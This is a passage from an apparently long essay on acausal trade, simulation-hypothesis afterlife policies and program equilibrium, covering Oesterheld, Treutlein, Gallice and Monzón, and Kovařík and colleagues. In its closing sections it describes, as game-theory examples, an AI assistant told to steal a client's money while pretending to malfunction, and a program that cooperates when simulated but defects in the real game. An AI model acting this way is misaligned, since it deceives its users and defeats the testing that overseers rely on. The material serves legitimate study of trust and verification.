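Another commenter had a better objection, because it doesn't depend on rejecting evidential reasoning. Two calculators that multiply 678 by 987 will show the same number, because they carry out the same short calculation. Deciding whether to compromise with aliens is far more complicated, and a small difference in reasoning could reverse the decision. Newcomb's predictor avoids this problem by modelling the player in detail, but nobody has made sure that the aliens' reasoning matches ours. The aliens may also follow causal decision theory, in which case they will choose selfishly.

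How strong the link must be depends on how many civilisations there are. If we switch to the compromise, we lose 7 at home and gain 2 from each of the nine others that also switches. Our switching therefore has to make each of them about 39 percentage points more likely to switch, which is a large effect to expect from a vague similarity. If there are instead 1,000 civilisations, 100 for each goal, and we are equally linked to all of them, just over 0.6 percentage points is enough, even though the 99 others who share our goal would also be giving up their best strategy.

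A large number of distant agents can make a weak correlation between their choices and ours matter more, but it can't create a correlation where there is none. In a big enough universe, some agents probably think almost exactly as we do. These near-copies might, however, also share our values, which would leave us with nothing to trade. Oesterheld replies that the same way of making decisions can serve almost any values, so even a group of sadists could cooperate superrationally to get more time for torture. Oesterheld seems right that this is possible, but nobody has data on how often aliens combine our way of making decisions with different values.

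Treutlein (2023) models the idea formally in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. He sorts players into types, each with its own values and circumstances, and gives every player beliefs about how common the other types are. He assumes that the value of what happens in different places adds up. He proves that if the players' choices are independent, even superrational players can do no better than to pursue their own values where they are.

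When choices are linked, Treutlein looks for what the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn calls a dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about what everyone will do under which each player's act is the best available, given what she can infer from it about the others' choices. In one of his examples, there are two equally common types of player, and everyone's choices match perfectly. A player can do something worth 3 to her own type and nothing to the other, or something worth 2 to both. With only one other player, she expects 4 from helping both types and 4.5 from helping only her own, so she should not cooperate. With ten others, she expects 22 from helping both and 18 from helping only her own, so she should cooperate.

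Treutlein also proves that an outcome can be an equilibrium of this kind whenever it is at least as good for every type as acting separately. So cooperation is consistent with everyone doing what is best by the evidence, but so are many other arrangements, including no cooperation at all. The proof gives players beliefs that support the outcome, such as that the others will abandon the arrangement if they do. It can't show that actual civilisations should have those beliefs.

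In Treutlein's model, suspecting that players of another type don't reason as you do reduces the gains from cooperating in the same way as thinking that the type is rarer. In one version with two types, the gains shrink roughly with the square of each type's belief in the other, so halving the belief leaves about a quarter of the gains. They shrink more slowly if the returns on resources diminish faster. Treutlein assumes that the players share the same prior beliefs, and he warns that the analysis might collapse without this.

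### A common cause, and knowing your own reasons

Natural selection might link civilisations that don't reason alike. Perhaps intelligent species nearly always evolve from animals that looked after their young and lived in groups, and perhaps this tends to make them kind to anyone they create. Our kindness would then be evidence that our simulators are kind. But deciding to build afterlives wouldn't necessarily add to that evidence.

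Oesterheld discusses a parallel case from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A gene makes people like chewing gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Gum actually gives some protection:

| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

Most chewers have the gene, so chewers die far more often than other people. Chewing therefore seems to be evidence that you have the gene, and evidential decision theory seems to recommend against it, even though chewing protects you. Oesterheld argues that the theory doesn't have to recommend this, because if the gene works by giving people a craving, and you decide by studying the table, you can't infer from your decision whether you have the craving. Similarly, wet grass is no sign of rain if you know that the sprinkler has been on.

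A selfish simulation policy has this problem too. Building afterlives out of kindness could be a sign that civilisations like ours are kind, but building them to improve our own prospects would mainly be a sign that such civilisations act in their own interest. We can also learn a good deal about how kind we are without building anything, from our history and from our feelings about the people we might create.

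Oesterheld's general rule is that acting for a certain reason gives you no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason. If you play against nineteen people who make fun of superrationality, cooperating for superrational reasons is pointless. If we build afterlives to get evidence that we will have one ourselves, we learn something only about simulators who might have built them for the same reason. Simulators who acted from kindness, or who wanted to study history, would have made the same choice whatever we concluded about Newcomb's problem.

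Good evidence about the other players can also break the link between your choice and theirs. In another of Oesterheld's examples, you are about to post your decision to cooperate when a postal worker, whose predictions are almost never wrong, tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your cooperating is no longer evidence that they will cooperate, so evidential decision theory now recommends defecting. Since every player hears something similar, nearly all of them defect, and they would have done better if they had resolved beforehand to ignore him. Policy-level theories recommend ignoring him even if you never resolved to.

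If we have simulators, the world around us is a message of this kind. Its cancer and famine are presumably better evidence about the people who made it than our plans for distant computers are. The more we learn about them from the world, the less our own decision can add. A civilisation might try to ignore this evidence and choose the rule it would have wanted before it knew anything about its world, but this would work only if its simulators chose the same way.

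### Prediction without a meeting

Agents who think quite differently could still match their choices if each had a good enough model of the other. Acausal trade usually relies on this, with each agent cooperating only if it predicts that the other will. This can lead to an endless loop, because I must predict your choice before making mine, and your choice depends on your prediction of mine. Computer programs that can read each other's code can sometimes escape the loop, but we have no access to our simulators' minds.

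Oesterheld notes that if one party can observe the other, only the party that can't observe needs a model of the other. Our simulators can presumably observe us, so we need a model of them, and we don't have one. They might also have predicted, before creating us, that we would decide to build afterlives, and treated us well for that reason. But they would then be choosing to reward us, and their choice wouldn't follow from any similarity between them and us.

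### Which choices count as the same

Even agents who reason alike will choose alike only if they face the same problem, though the problems can differ in details such as the players' names. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like the rule to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", so that everyone else cooperates while he defects. This can't work, because the others don't care what his name is. If they think as he does, they will look for an excuse too, and a player called Dana will make the same exception for herself.

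We can describe the problem so narrowly that nobody else faces it, or so broadly that we should expect to match anyone who ever had the chance to be generous. Oesterheld says that humans have decent intuitions about links between choices but that nobody knows the general principles, and he suspects that they aren't simple. He compares this to the difficulty of applying Kant's categorical imperative, which tells you to act only on a rule that you could want everyone to follow. Any act fits many rules, and it is hard to say which one you are acting on. One commenter on *Babyeater's dilemma* suggested that we can choose whom we are playing with, as long as we expect them to choose as we do, but we would still need a reason to expect that.

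Unequal positions make this harder. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players with different tastes own different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake, and can post each other slices. One player sends a slice of strawberry to another who loves it. Even if all three think alike, it is unclear whether her gift is evidence that she will get vanilla in return, and if so, how much.

A civilisation with a simulation policy has to decide what counts as doing for others what it hopes its own simulators did for it. It could simulate one small village and give everyone in it a pleasant extra weekend after death, which would take few resources and would in some sense be building an afterlife. But if it looks for the least demanding act that qualifies, it has reason to suspect that its simulators did the same.

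### Simulators who are not like us

Our simulators differ from us in at least one important way, which is that they had the computers to simulate us when they made their decision. We would be making ours long before we had such computers, when resolving to be generous requires almost no sacrifice. If they never made a resolution at our stage, the decision of theirs that matters to us is one we haven't yet faced.

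They may also have known more than we do, which could have led them to a different conclusion even if they began by thinking exactly as we do. If they had learned that they were at the base level, an evidential decision theorist among them would have had no selfish reason to run simulations. They might have settled questions about decision theory and self-location that we still argue about, or known from experience how other civilisations behave.

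Their motives are perhaps the greatest difficulty. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that we have simulators, that one in five simulators would act on evidence of this kind, and that one in ten of those faced a decision close enough to ours. Suppose also that for this small group, our deciding to build makes it 50 percentage points more likely that they provided an afterlife. If our choice has no bearing on the others or on whether we are simulated at all, it raises our chance of an afterlife by

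0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005

or half a percentage point. The prize would have to be worth more than 200 times the cost. Trillions of happy years might be worth that much, but every figure in the calculation is a guess, and any of them could be zero.

Oesterheld's argument about large numbers doesn't help a selfish builder. In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent who cares about the whole universe gains from every distant civilisation that cooperates, so weak correlations with a billion civilisations are worth far more than a weak correlation with one. But someone who wants an afterlife for herself can get it only from her own simulators. If a billion civilisations each become 1% more likely to build, she can be almost sure that millions more of them will, but the chance that her own simulators are among them has risen by only 1%.

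A civilisation that cares about what happens in places it will never see could benefit from a very large number of weak links between its choices and those of distant civilisations. One commenter on *Babyeater's dilemma* proposed simulating many kinds of alien civilisation, both to find out what they value and to do them a favour, provided the simulated aliens were glad to exist. If the aliens reason as we do, they may be creating happy humans somewhere for the same reason. This is close to a simulation policy, but it appeals only to people who want happy humans to exist in distant places, whether or not they themselves are among those humans.

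## Simulators who watch and reward

A selfish builder's simulators have already decided how to treat her, so she has to worry about whether they think as she does. Suppose instead that they are still deciding. In the mountain hut example, the previous party has gone home and stopped paying attention. Now imagine that it watches through a camera from the valley and unlocks a store of firewood for anyone who starts chopping wood for the next party. The new arrivals no longer need to ask whether the previous party reasoned as they do, because they will have a warm night if they chop.

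Simulators could watch us in the same way and give an afterlife to people who adopt the simulation policy. Adopting it would then cause the reward, so even causal decision theory could recommend it. We wouldn't have to be sure we were being simulated. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001) that we should base our decisions on a weighted average over the worlds we might be living in. If an act would have different results in a simulated world, and we care about those results, then any chance of being simulated should influence us, and a larger chance should influence us more.

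In the earlier figures, building loses us 1 unit of value and an afterlife gains us 100. If there is a 50% chance that we have simulators, and 5% of simulators would give an afterlife only to people who adopt the policy, then adopting it has a 2.5% chance of getting us an afterlife. That chance is worth 2.5, which is more than the 1 we lose by building. The 5% excludes simulators who would give us an afterlife anyway and those who would never give us one, because neither kind gives us a reason to build.

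Simulators could also reward individuals. A single donation is only weak evidence about what whole civilisations do, but Bostrom points out that simulators could monitor everything that happens in the worlds they run. They could therefore reward a woman who left her savings to a simulation fund, even if her civilisation never built a simulation.

All of this requires someone to be watching. The 2015 post *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* suggests that simulations might run unobserved, on machines that self-replicating probes had built around distant stars. It guesses that people who created worlds in the hope of an afterlife would be especially likely to leave those worlds alone. If so, the builders it describes would not notice our good intentions.

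### From the base level down

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom describes simulators as in some ways like gods, because they can see everything and work miracles. But all of them except those at the base level have more powerful gods of their own. If nobody can be sure of being at the base level, everybody has to consider that simulators may reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. So even the base civilisation may have a reason to behave ethically. This strengthens everyone else's reason to do so, in what Bostrom calls a virtuous circle.

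He offered this as speculation, and added that the practical implications of living in a simulation are "not all that radical". He was also writing about ethical behaviour in general, which may or may not include creating simulated people. Someone who thinks it cruel to put billions of people through a first life could accept his argument and still refuse to run simulations.

A small tree of worlds illustrates how the incentive would work for a simulation policy. The base level runs ten worlds, and each of these runs ten more. The hundred worlds at the bottom lack the resources to run any. Every civilisation that runs worlds gives up 1 unit, which covers both the worlds and their afterlives, and rewards the worlds below it that run worlds too. A reward is worth 100 units.

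| Level | Number of worlds | Who can reward it | Gain from building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base level | 1 | Nobody | −1 |
| First simulated level | 10 | The base level | 99 |
| Second simulated level | 100 | The first simulated level | Cannot build |

Benefits only pass downward, so simulators at the base level can give them but never receive them. If they knew they were at the base level, they would have no selfish reason to build simulations. Suppose they ran ten worlds anyway, for research. They would still have no selfish reason to reward the inhabitants for building simulations of their own. If the inhabitants also knew which level they were on, they would expect no reward and wouldn't build either, so the incentive would disappear level by level, starting from the base.

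Civilisations' ignorance of whether they have simulators prevents this. Eleven civilisations in the tree can build, and ten of them have simulators. One that knows only that it is among the eleven should expect about 89.9 from building, as in the earlier example where every civilisation built. The base level reasons the same way, so it builds in the hope of a reward, even though it has no simulators to give one.

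However, if the tree had only one simulated level, and that level lacked the computing power to simulate anyone, a civilisation with big enough computers could work out that it was at the base level and lose its incentive to run simulations. Simulators could avoid this by rewarding a resolution that people make before they know what computers they will have. The base civilisation would then make the resolution too. But it would discover its position once its computers worked, so the resolution would have to be a precommitment it couldn't escape.

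Rewarding resolutions would also help the hundred worlds at the bottom, which account for about 91% of the simulated civilisations in the tree and would get nothing if simulators rewarded only actual building. *The View From Ground Level*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes another kind of lowest level. Its inhabitants can build as many computers as they like, but no simulation they run can contain anyone conscious, because their simulators have left out whatever consciousness requires. People there could keep their promise to build simulations without learning that no one in them was conscious. Their simulators could reward them without having more people to look after, but would still have to supply the computing power.

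In Greene's story of Margaret, the program kills any simulated Margaret who decides to run it. If the program rewards her instead, causal decision theory can give two answers. If she is sure that she will run it, she should conclude that the original Margaret ran it too and that she is almost certainly in a simulation, where running it would bring her the reward. If she is sure that she will refrain, she should conclude that the original refrained too and that there are no simulations, so running it would bring her nothing. Each decision therefore supports itself, rather than undermining itself as it does in Greene's version.

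A civilisation of causal decision theorists could therefore reasonably either build or refrain, depending on which it expected to do. Evidential decision theory recommends building, since it is better to be a rewarded copy than an unrewarded original. The problem of causal decision theory allowing both choices is less serious if people might simulate us for other reasons, because a civilisation that expected to refrain could then still think someone was watching.

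### Who would pay for the rewards?

Simulators who reward us get nothing back. They reward us only after seeing what we decide, so the reward can't change our decision. If they withheld it to save computing power, nobody in our world could warn the inhabitants of another world.

Perhaps simulators run these simulations because they think someone is watching them. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a forum proposal for rewarding simulated AIs that are kind to weaker agents, uses this idea to explain why the people running the test would not punish an unkind AI too harshly, since they might be in such a test themselves. But it gives a different motive for running the test, partly that people value divine justice for its own sake.

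Being watched gives simulators a reason to build simulations only if their own simulators care whether they do. The base level must believe that someone above it rewards civilisations that build simulations and reward the worlds below them by the same rule. This is a conditional policy of treating others well only if they have done the same or would have. If every level believed this policy was in force and was unsure of its own position, each would have a reason to follow it.

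But many other rules would support themselves equally well. Suppose each level believed that its simulators rewarded worlds that carved stone cats and taught the worlds below to do the same. Each level would then have the same reason to carve cats. The possibility of being watched could keep a custom going once everyone believed in it, but it doesn't explain why the custom would be to build afterlives.

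Kind simulators would need no incentive to treat simulated people well. Facal (2024) argues in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* that simulators would most probably regard simulated people as moral subjects, because humanity's moral concern has widened over time. Given how much evil there is in our world, he takes this as evidence that we are not simulated. Kindness also fails to explain why the reward would depend on adopting the policy. A kind simulator would surely want to help people who never considered the policy, such as a child who died of plague in 1350.

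*Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* suggests a more selfish motive. Simulators in higher worlds might punish those in lower worlds for not creating simulations with heavens, until such simulations were universal or nearly universal. When a sceptic asked why such powerful people would want to change our beliefs, the author replied that builders care about their *own* confidence of having an afterlife. The author added that if such an arrangement already exists, we might "get in trouble for not conforming in advance".

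Simulators seem unlikely to rely on threats, even though threats would take fewer resources than rewards because they have to be carried out only when a world refuses, while every world that complies has to be rewarded. People can't give in to a threat they have never heard of, and nobody has told us of one. It would also be strange to punish billions of people to make heavens more common. And simulators who forced the worlds below them to build would learn little about whether anyone builds freely, which is what they would want to know about their own simulators.

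### Cooperation in a queue

Bostrom's base civilisation behaves well only because it doesn't know that it is at the base level. Gallice and Monzón (2018), in *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty*, prove that this kind of uncertainty about position can make selfish people cooperate even when each plays only once.

In one of their examples, ten players take turns either putting 1 into a common pool or keeping it. At the end, the organiser multiplies the pool by 2.5 and divides it equally among the ten, so a player gets back only a quarter of what she puts in. Each player is equally likely to be in any position and doesn't know which she is in. Suppose each can see what the player just before her did, and they all follow the rule "contribute unless you have seen someone defect".

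If everyone contributes, everyone gains 1.5. A player who defects causes everyone behind her to defect too, but she still gets her share of what the people ahead of her put in. The tenth player has nobody behind her and would get 2.25 by defecting. If the players knew their positions, she would defect, the ninth would then have no reason to contribute, and by the same reasoning nobody would contribute. But a player who has seen one contribution knows only that she is somewhere between second and tenth. On average, five people have contributed before her, so she expects 1.25 from defecting and prefers to contribute.

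More generally, suppose there are *n* players, each sees the last *m* choices, and the organiser multiplies the pool by *r*. Full contribution is possible in equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by departing from her strategy, if

*r* ≥ 2 × (1 + (*m* − 1)/(*n* − *m* + 1))

Below that threshold, nobody contributes. The threshold is exactly 2 when each player sees one predecessor, and about 2.2 when ten players each see two.

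Gallice and Monzón also let players receive a hint about their position. With ten players who each see two predecessors, the multiplier must be at least 3.6 if the hints are right half the time, and 7.6 if they are right nine times in ten. The same proof works for a prisoner's dilemma in which each player's choice is played against every other player's. In that game, with the same numbers, the payoff from defecting against a cooperator can be at most 64% higher than the payoff from cooperating with one.

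The result about hints also applies to simulators who watch. A civilisation with strong evidence that it is at the base level could still have a reason to build simulations, but the reward would have to be larger. If it were 99.9% sure that nobody was simulating it, an afterlife would have to be worth more than 1,000 times the cost of building them, even if every simulator rewarded builders.

The rest of the proof does not carry over, mainly because we can't see what anyone above us has done. Each player in the queue, apart from the first, sees at least one earlier choice, so her own choice can influence the people behind her. We can't see whether our simulators reward anyone, or even whether we have simulators. Gallice and Monzón note that if players see nothing, the game is like one where everyone chooses at once, and full contribution is no longer an equilibrium.

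Their players also have a motive that we lack, which is to get the people behind them to contribute to a pool that everyone shares. Nothing the worlds below us did could make us richer. Our incentive would have to come from someone ahead of us in the queue who looked back and rewarded us, and their game has no such player. In their queue, the first player, who sees that nobody is ahead of her, has the strongest reason to contribute, and the last has none. In a chain of simulations, the first civilisation is the one with no reason, because nobody is ahead of it to reward it.

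The proof also assumes that everyone knows how many players there are and that all positions are equally likely. In a tree of simulations, later players exist only if earlier ones create them. Unequal numbers would help the policy, since there could be far more simulated civilisations than unsimulated ones. But a player in the queue must also know what the others will do if she defects. We don't know what our simulators would do if we refused to build, or whether they would prefer us to refuse.

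### What else simulators might reward

Hanson expects some simulators to be historians, but he thinks perhaps the vast majority of historical simulations will be for entertainment. In his example, someone in the future simulates a party at the turn of the millennium so that he can attend it. The simulation lasts one night and includes only the people in the building and a few others visible from it. If the guest leaves to wander the city, the computer may erase everyone at the party to make room for people in the street.

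A simulated partygoer who wanted to live as long as possible should keep the other guests happy and discourage them from leaving. She would have little reason to save for retirement, and none to send money to the poor in Ethiopia, because Ethiopia would not exist in her world. We know nothing so specific about our own situation, but Hanson thinks we should lean towards conduct that would help us in many possible simulations. He advises people to live more for today, take part in pivotal events, be entertaining, and keep any famous people around them happy, since a visitor would probably choose to play somebody famous.

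Hanson also advises us to care less about others, because some of them may be mindless extras. Bostrom also starts from the possibility that someone is simulating us, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Hanson considers simulators who play "a moral God" and reward praiseworthy lives. But we would have to guess which virtues appeal to people willing to play God, and he doubts that humility is one of them.

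The more serious problem for the simulation policy is that such simulations may be too short. If the simulation is a party that ends at dawn, a promise to build afterlives in five hundred years would not help the guests unless the visitor happened to like people who make such promises. Hanson does suggest one thing that might favour the policy, which is that simulators may prefer worlds that resemble their own past. Since that past led to very rich descendants, we should want our world to look as if it will too, and a world with plans for enormous computers might look right to them. But if Greene is right about what happens once we run simulations, it is safer to look as if we will one day run them than to do so.

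### Why starting simulations could be fatal

All the computing in a simulated world ultimately runs on computers at the base level. If a simulated civilisation starts running simulations, and the people inside those do the same, the demand for computing power could grow without limit. Greene compares this to using your computer to simulate yourself using your computer, a program that would never finish. Programmers today usually terminate programs that behave like this.

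Simulators could instead alter our world so that simulation computers never worked, or change our minds so that we no longer wanted them. Greene thinks this would ruin a simulation for research. To find out what caused the First World War, for example, historians would run a very large number of simulations with slightly different starting conditions and look for patterns. Changing the laws of physics or human psychology halfway through would make the results useless. Simulators could avoid this problem by terminating the simulation just before its inhabitants switched on simulations of their own.

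A limit on the number of levels would not reassure us either, because we might be at the last level that our simulators allow. If each world runs ten simulations and the base level permits three simulated levels, those levels contain 10, 100 and 1,000 worlds. About 90% of the simulated civilisations are then at the last level, where starting a simulation breaks the rule.

Our simulators could end our simulation without being malicious or even especially interested in us, just by doing what programmers already do. According to Thomas, Jenkins argued in 2006 that simulations would probably end at the point in history when the technology to create them first became widespread, so it would be futile to plan for anything beyond that date.

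Greene relies on the principle that it is irrational to run an experiment unless the chance that it will destroy us is exceedingly small. He doesn't claim that termination is likely. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, a safety group concluded that its collisions posed no threat. He thinks that if the group had found even a 0.001% chance of a giant implosion, scientists would have needed extreme benefits to justify continuing, and proof that no safer research could provide them.

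Greene accepts that every technology adds to the computing our simulators need, as do population growth and the exploration of other planets, but points out that those demands are limited and in principle predictable. Even a huge computer that simulated billions of blissful people would need only a fixed amount of computing. The special danger comes from simulated people who can run simulations of their own. This matters for the simulation policy because its builders want to create worlds that the inhabitants can't distinguish from the builders' own world, where people run simulations.

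The risk of termination can outweigh the expected reward for building simulations. The earlier example assumed a 50% chance that we had simulators and that 5% of simulators rewarded people who adopted the policy, so adopting it had an expected benefit of 2.5 and required a sacrifice of 1. Now suppose that some other simulators would terminate us for carrying out the policy, and that this would be as bad as an afterlife would be good. If they make up 3% of all simulators, the expected loss is 1.5 and the policy only breaks even. If they make up more, a selfish civilisation should not adopt it. The argument for the policy starts from the likelihood that we are simulated, but if terminators outnumber rewarders, stronger evidence that we are simulated makes the policy worse.

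A larger reward, such as a trillion happy lifetimes, might not outweigh the risk of termination, because termination could deprive us of just as much. If our simulators were going to give everyone an afterlife anyway, but abandoned the project because our attempt to earn one overloaded their computers, we would lose those lifetimes.

Simulators who had adopted the simulation policy themselves would have a reason to spare us. Greene observes that if we programmed our simulations to terminate before their inhabitants ran any, this would be evidence that someone had programmed ours the same way. Saad similarly notes that running simulations in which people like us have short lives would lower our own life expectancy. A civilisation that runs simulations to improve its own prospects would therefore want to let its simulated people run them too. But if each world runs ten more, each level needs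 about ten times as much computing as the one before, so the simulators would eventually have to stop some world from running simulations. The kindest way would be to move everyone in that world to the afterlife early.

Saad describes how we could reduce the danger by running simulations in which people like us cannot create anyone like themselves. The more of these simulations there were, the more reason we would have to think that people who can create them, as we could, are not simulated themselves. We would then have less to fear from termination, but also less hope of an afterlife, because nobody can reward us if nobody is simulating us.

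## Letting another player simulate you before you act

Simulators who watch us can respond only after we act, but a player who can simulate us in advance can respond before then. In that case, committing to be simulated means making ourselves predictable, so that the other player has a reason to treat us well. Most of the research on this is about AI systems, since another party can copy and run software but not a person.

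### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines players writing computer programs to play a game for them. Each program can read the other programs' code before it picks a move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

Suppose that each of two players can either take $1 or give the other player $3. This is the earlier prisoner's dilemma with 1 added to every payoff:

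| | The other gives $3 | The other takes $1 |
|---|---|---|
| I give $3 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| I take $1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Taking the dollar still dominates. But a player could submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate, and otherwise defect". The other player then gets $3 by submitting the same program and at most $1 by submitting anything else. So if both submit it, each gets $3 and neither has a reason to change. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this, because the program she submits causes the other program to respond as it does.

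This program is fragile because it compares text. If one programmer types an extra space, the two programs are no longer identical and they defect. The players have to agree on the exact code beforehand, which strangers can't do.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold her down to by punishing her, which is $1 in this game. For example, one player could give 60% of the time while the other always gives, which gets them $3.40 and $1.80 respectively. The first player could give as rarely as one time in three, leaving the other with only $1. Caspar Oesterheld told Daniel Filan, in the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that he has mixed feelings about results like this, since they allow very bad outcomes as well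 as good ones.

### A program that sometimes cooperates without looking

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. The obvious way is to run the other program and copy its move. But if both players submit programs like this, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever reaches a decision.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with a small change:

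1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with this program as its opponent, and copy its move.

Suppose ε is 1% and both players submit this program. My program will probably start a simulation of yours, which will probably start a simulation of mine, and so on. But every run has a 1% chance of cooperating without starting another simulation, so the chain ends with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99, and the chance that the chain reaches 1,000 is less than one in 20,000.

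The last run in the chain cooperates, because the program cooperates when it doesn't simulate the other player. The run that started it copies this move, and so does each earlier run, until my actual program cooperates. Yours cooperates for the same reason, so we each get $3. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the earlier rounds happen only in the simulations.

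Now suppose that you submit a program that always defects. Mine gives you $3 by chance with probability ε. The rest of the time it simulates your program, sees it defect, and defects too. You always keep your own dollar, so you expect

1 + 3ε

which is $1.03 when ε is 1%. You could have had $3 by cooperating. Defecting would pay only if 1 + 3ε were more than 3, so it doesn't pay as long as ε is below two thirds.

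A program that cooperates some of the time does no better. If yours cooperates with probability *p*, mine cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and you expect

(1 − *p*) + 3(ε + (1 − ε)*p*) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*

When ε is below two thirds, this increases with *p*, so you should always cooperate. I also risk little, because against a constant defector I expect 1 − ε, or 99 cents, one cent less than I would get by always defecting.

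You would do best with a program that cooperated in simulations and defected in the real game, but it would need some way to tell the two apart. My program prevents this by giving the simulated copy of your program exactly the same input that the real one receives.

A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but slower, because the average number of simulations is roughly 1/ε. The program also fails with more than two players. If each of three programs simulates both of the others, every run starts almost two new ones on average, and the simulations multiply faster than they end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each simulation receives the list with at least one number removed from the front, and a run stops simulating if the first number on its list is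 below ε, so all the branches end at the same number.

Cooper and colleagues prove that when players share a list of random numbers, simulation can sustain any outcome that everyone strictly prefers to being punished. Without a shared list, simulation can't sustain all of these outcomes. Suppose Alice plays with two others, and her program occasionally defects, depending on her private random numbers. The other two simulate her with their own random numbers, so one may see her defect while the other sees her cooperate. If it takes both of them to punish her, she may go unpunished.

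Filan also worried that Oesterheld's program cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and get $4. It would likewise cooperate with a rock that had "cooperate" written on it. Oesterheld replied that a simple cooperator might be part of a test. An opponent who knows the theory could choose at random between a program that always cooperates and a program that cooperates only if yours cooperates with the first. When your program meets the first, it may be inside a simulation that the second is running, and defecting would then lose you the $3.

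Oesterheld's reply assumes that a strategist wrote the opposing program. Filan also gave the example of his water bottle, and Oesterheld agreed that nobody has any reason to simulate how a program would treat a water bottle.

### Agreement by proof

Two programs can also cooperate without running each other. For example, each can search for a proof that if it cooperates, the other will too, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If the programs are identical, the proof is trivial, because both halves of that claim describe the same code. If they differ only in spacing, the proof is just slightly longer.

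*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system of proof can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.

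Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. This follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove that if P has a proof, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P. Both programs find this proof and cooperate.

But a search through all possible proofs might never end, and a program that is still searching can't defect. Oesterheld explained to Filan that Andrew Critch dealt with this in 2019 by proving that a version of Löb's theorem still holds when each program searches only proofs up to a certain length. The two programs can have different limits, provided that both are high enough.

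Proof-based programs even cooperate with Oesterheld's program. The first kind of proof-seeker looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other cooperates". It can easily find one, because Oesterheld's program either cooperates outright or simulates the other program and copies its move, so both programs cooperate.

The logic doesn't favour cooperation, though. If the programs instead looked for a proof that the other would defect, and defected on finding one, they would both defect. Whichever outcome the programmers chose to look for becomes self-fulfilling. In practice, it may also be impossible to prove anything useful about a program as opaque as a large neural network. It is usually much easier to run such a program and see what it does, which is one reason Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation.

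### Paying to simulate the other player

In many situations only one side can simulate the other, and doing so takes time or money. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, give the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in a bank account that earns no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble share equally. But Bobble might have told it to steal all $150,000 while pretending to malfunction. Alice expects this, so she turns down the offer and neither of them makes anything.

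Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code. Alice can now pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a closed environment and find out what it will do. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars for Alice and then Bobble, are:

| | The AI cooperates | The AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

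This doesn't lead to perfect trust, because if Bobble's AI always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and then Bobble would be tempted to steal. There is an equilibrium in which both randomise. Bobble's AI defects 7% of the time, which is just enough to make simulating worth its price, since 7% of the $100,000 Alice might lose is $7,000. Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly. If Bobble's AI defects, it gets $150,000 one time in six, which averages $25,000, the same as it gets by cooperating. Alice expects to make $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

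Lowering the price of a simulation doesn't change how often Alice runs one, because her rate has to stay at five in six to keep Bobble indifferent. Instead, Bobble defects less often. At a price of $1,000, Bobble would defect only 1% of the time, and Alice would expect to make $23,750. At $20,000, she would expect to make nothing.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulation takes few enough resources, it makes possible an outcome that is better for both players when the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated. The result covers games where both players would gain if that player could openly commit to a move, apart from some games with ties. However, there is still a bad equilibrium in which Bobble defects most of the time and Alice walks out without simulating. The proof also doesn't extend to games in general, and they show that there is probably no fast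 method of telling, for every game, whether simulation would help.

In this model, a simulation reveals the AI's exact move, even if the AI decides at random. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, consider a simulation that reveals only the probability of each move, and find that trust can collapse again. In their version, cooperation earns Alice and Bob $20,000 each, Alice can lose $100,000, and a simulation costs $2,000. Bob sends a robot that always cooperates. He then realises that Alice would still trust the robot after simulating it if it cooperated only 99% of the time. By the same reasoning, he can go down to five times in six, where trusting the robot gains her nothing on average. But then she can't recover the $2,000, so she doesn't simulate. She can't trust the robot without simulating it either,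 so she walks out.

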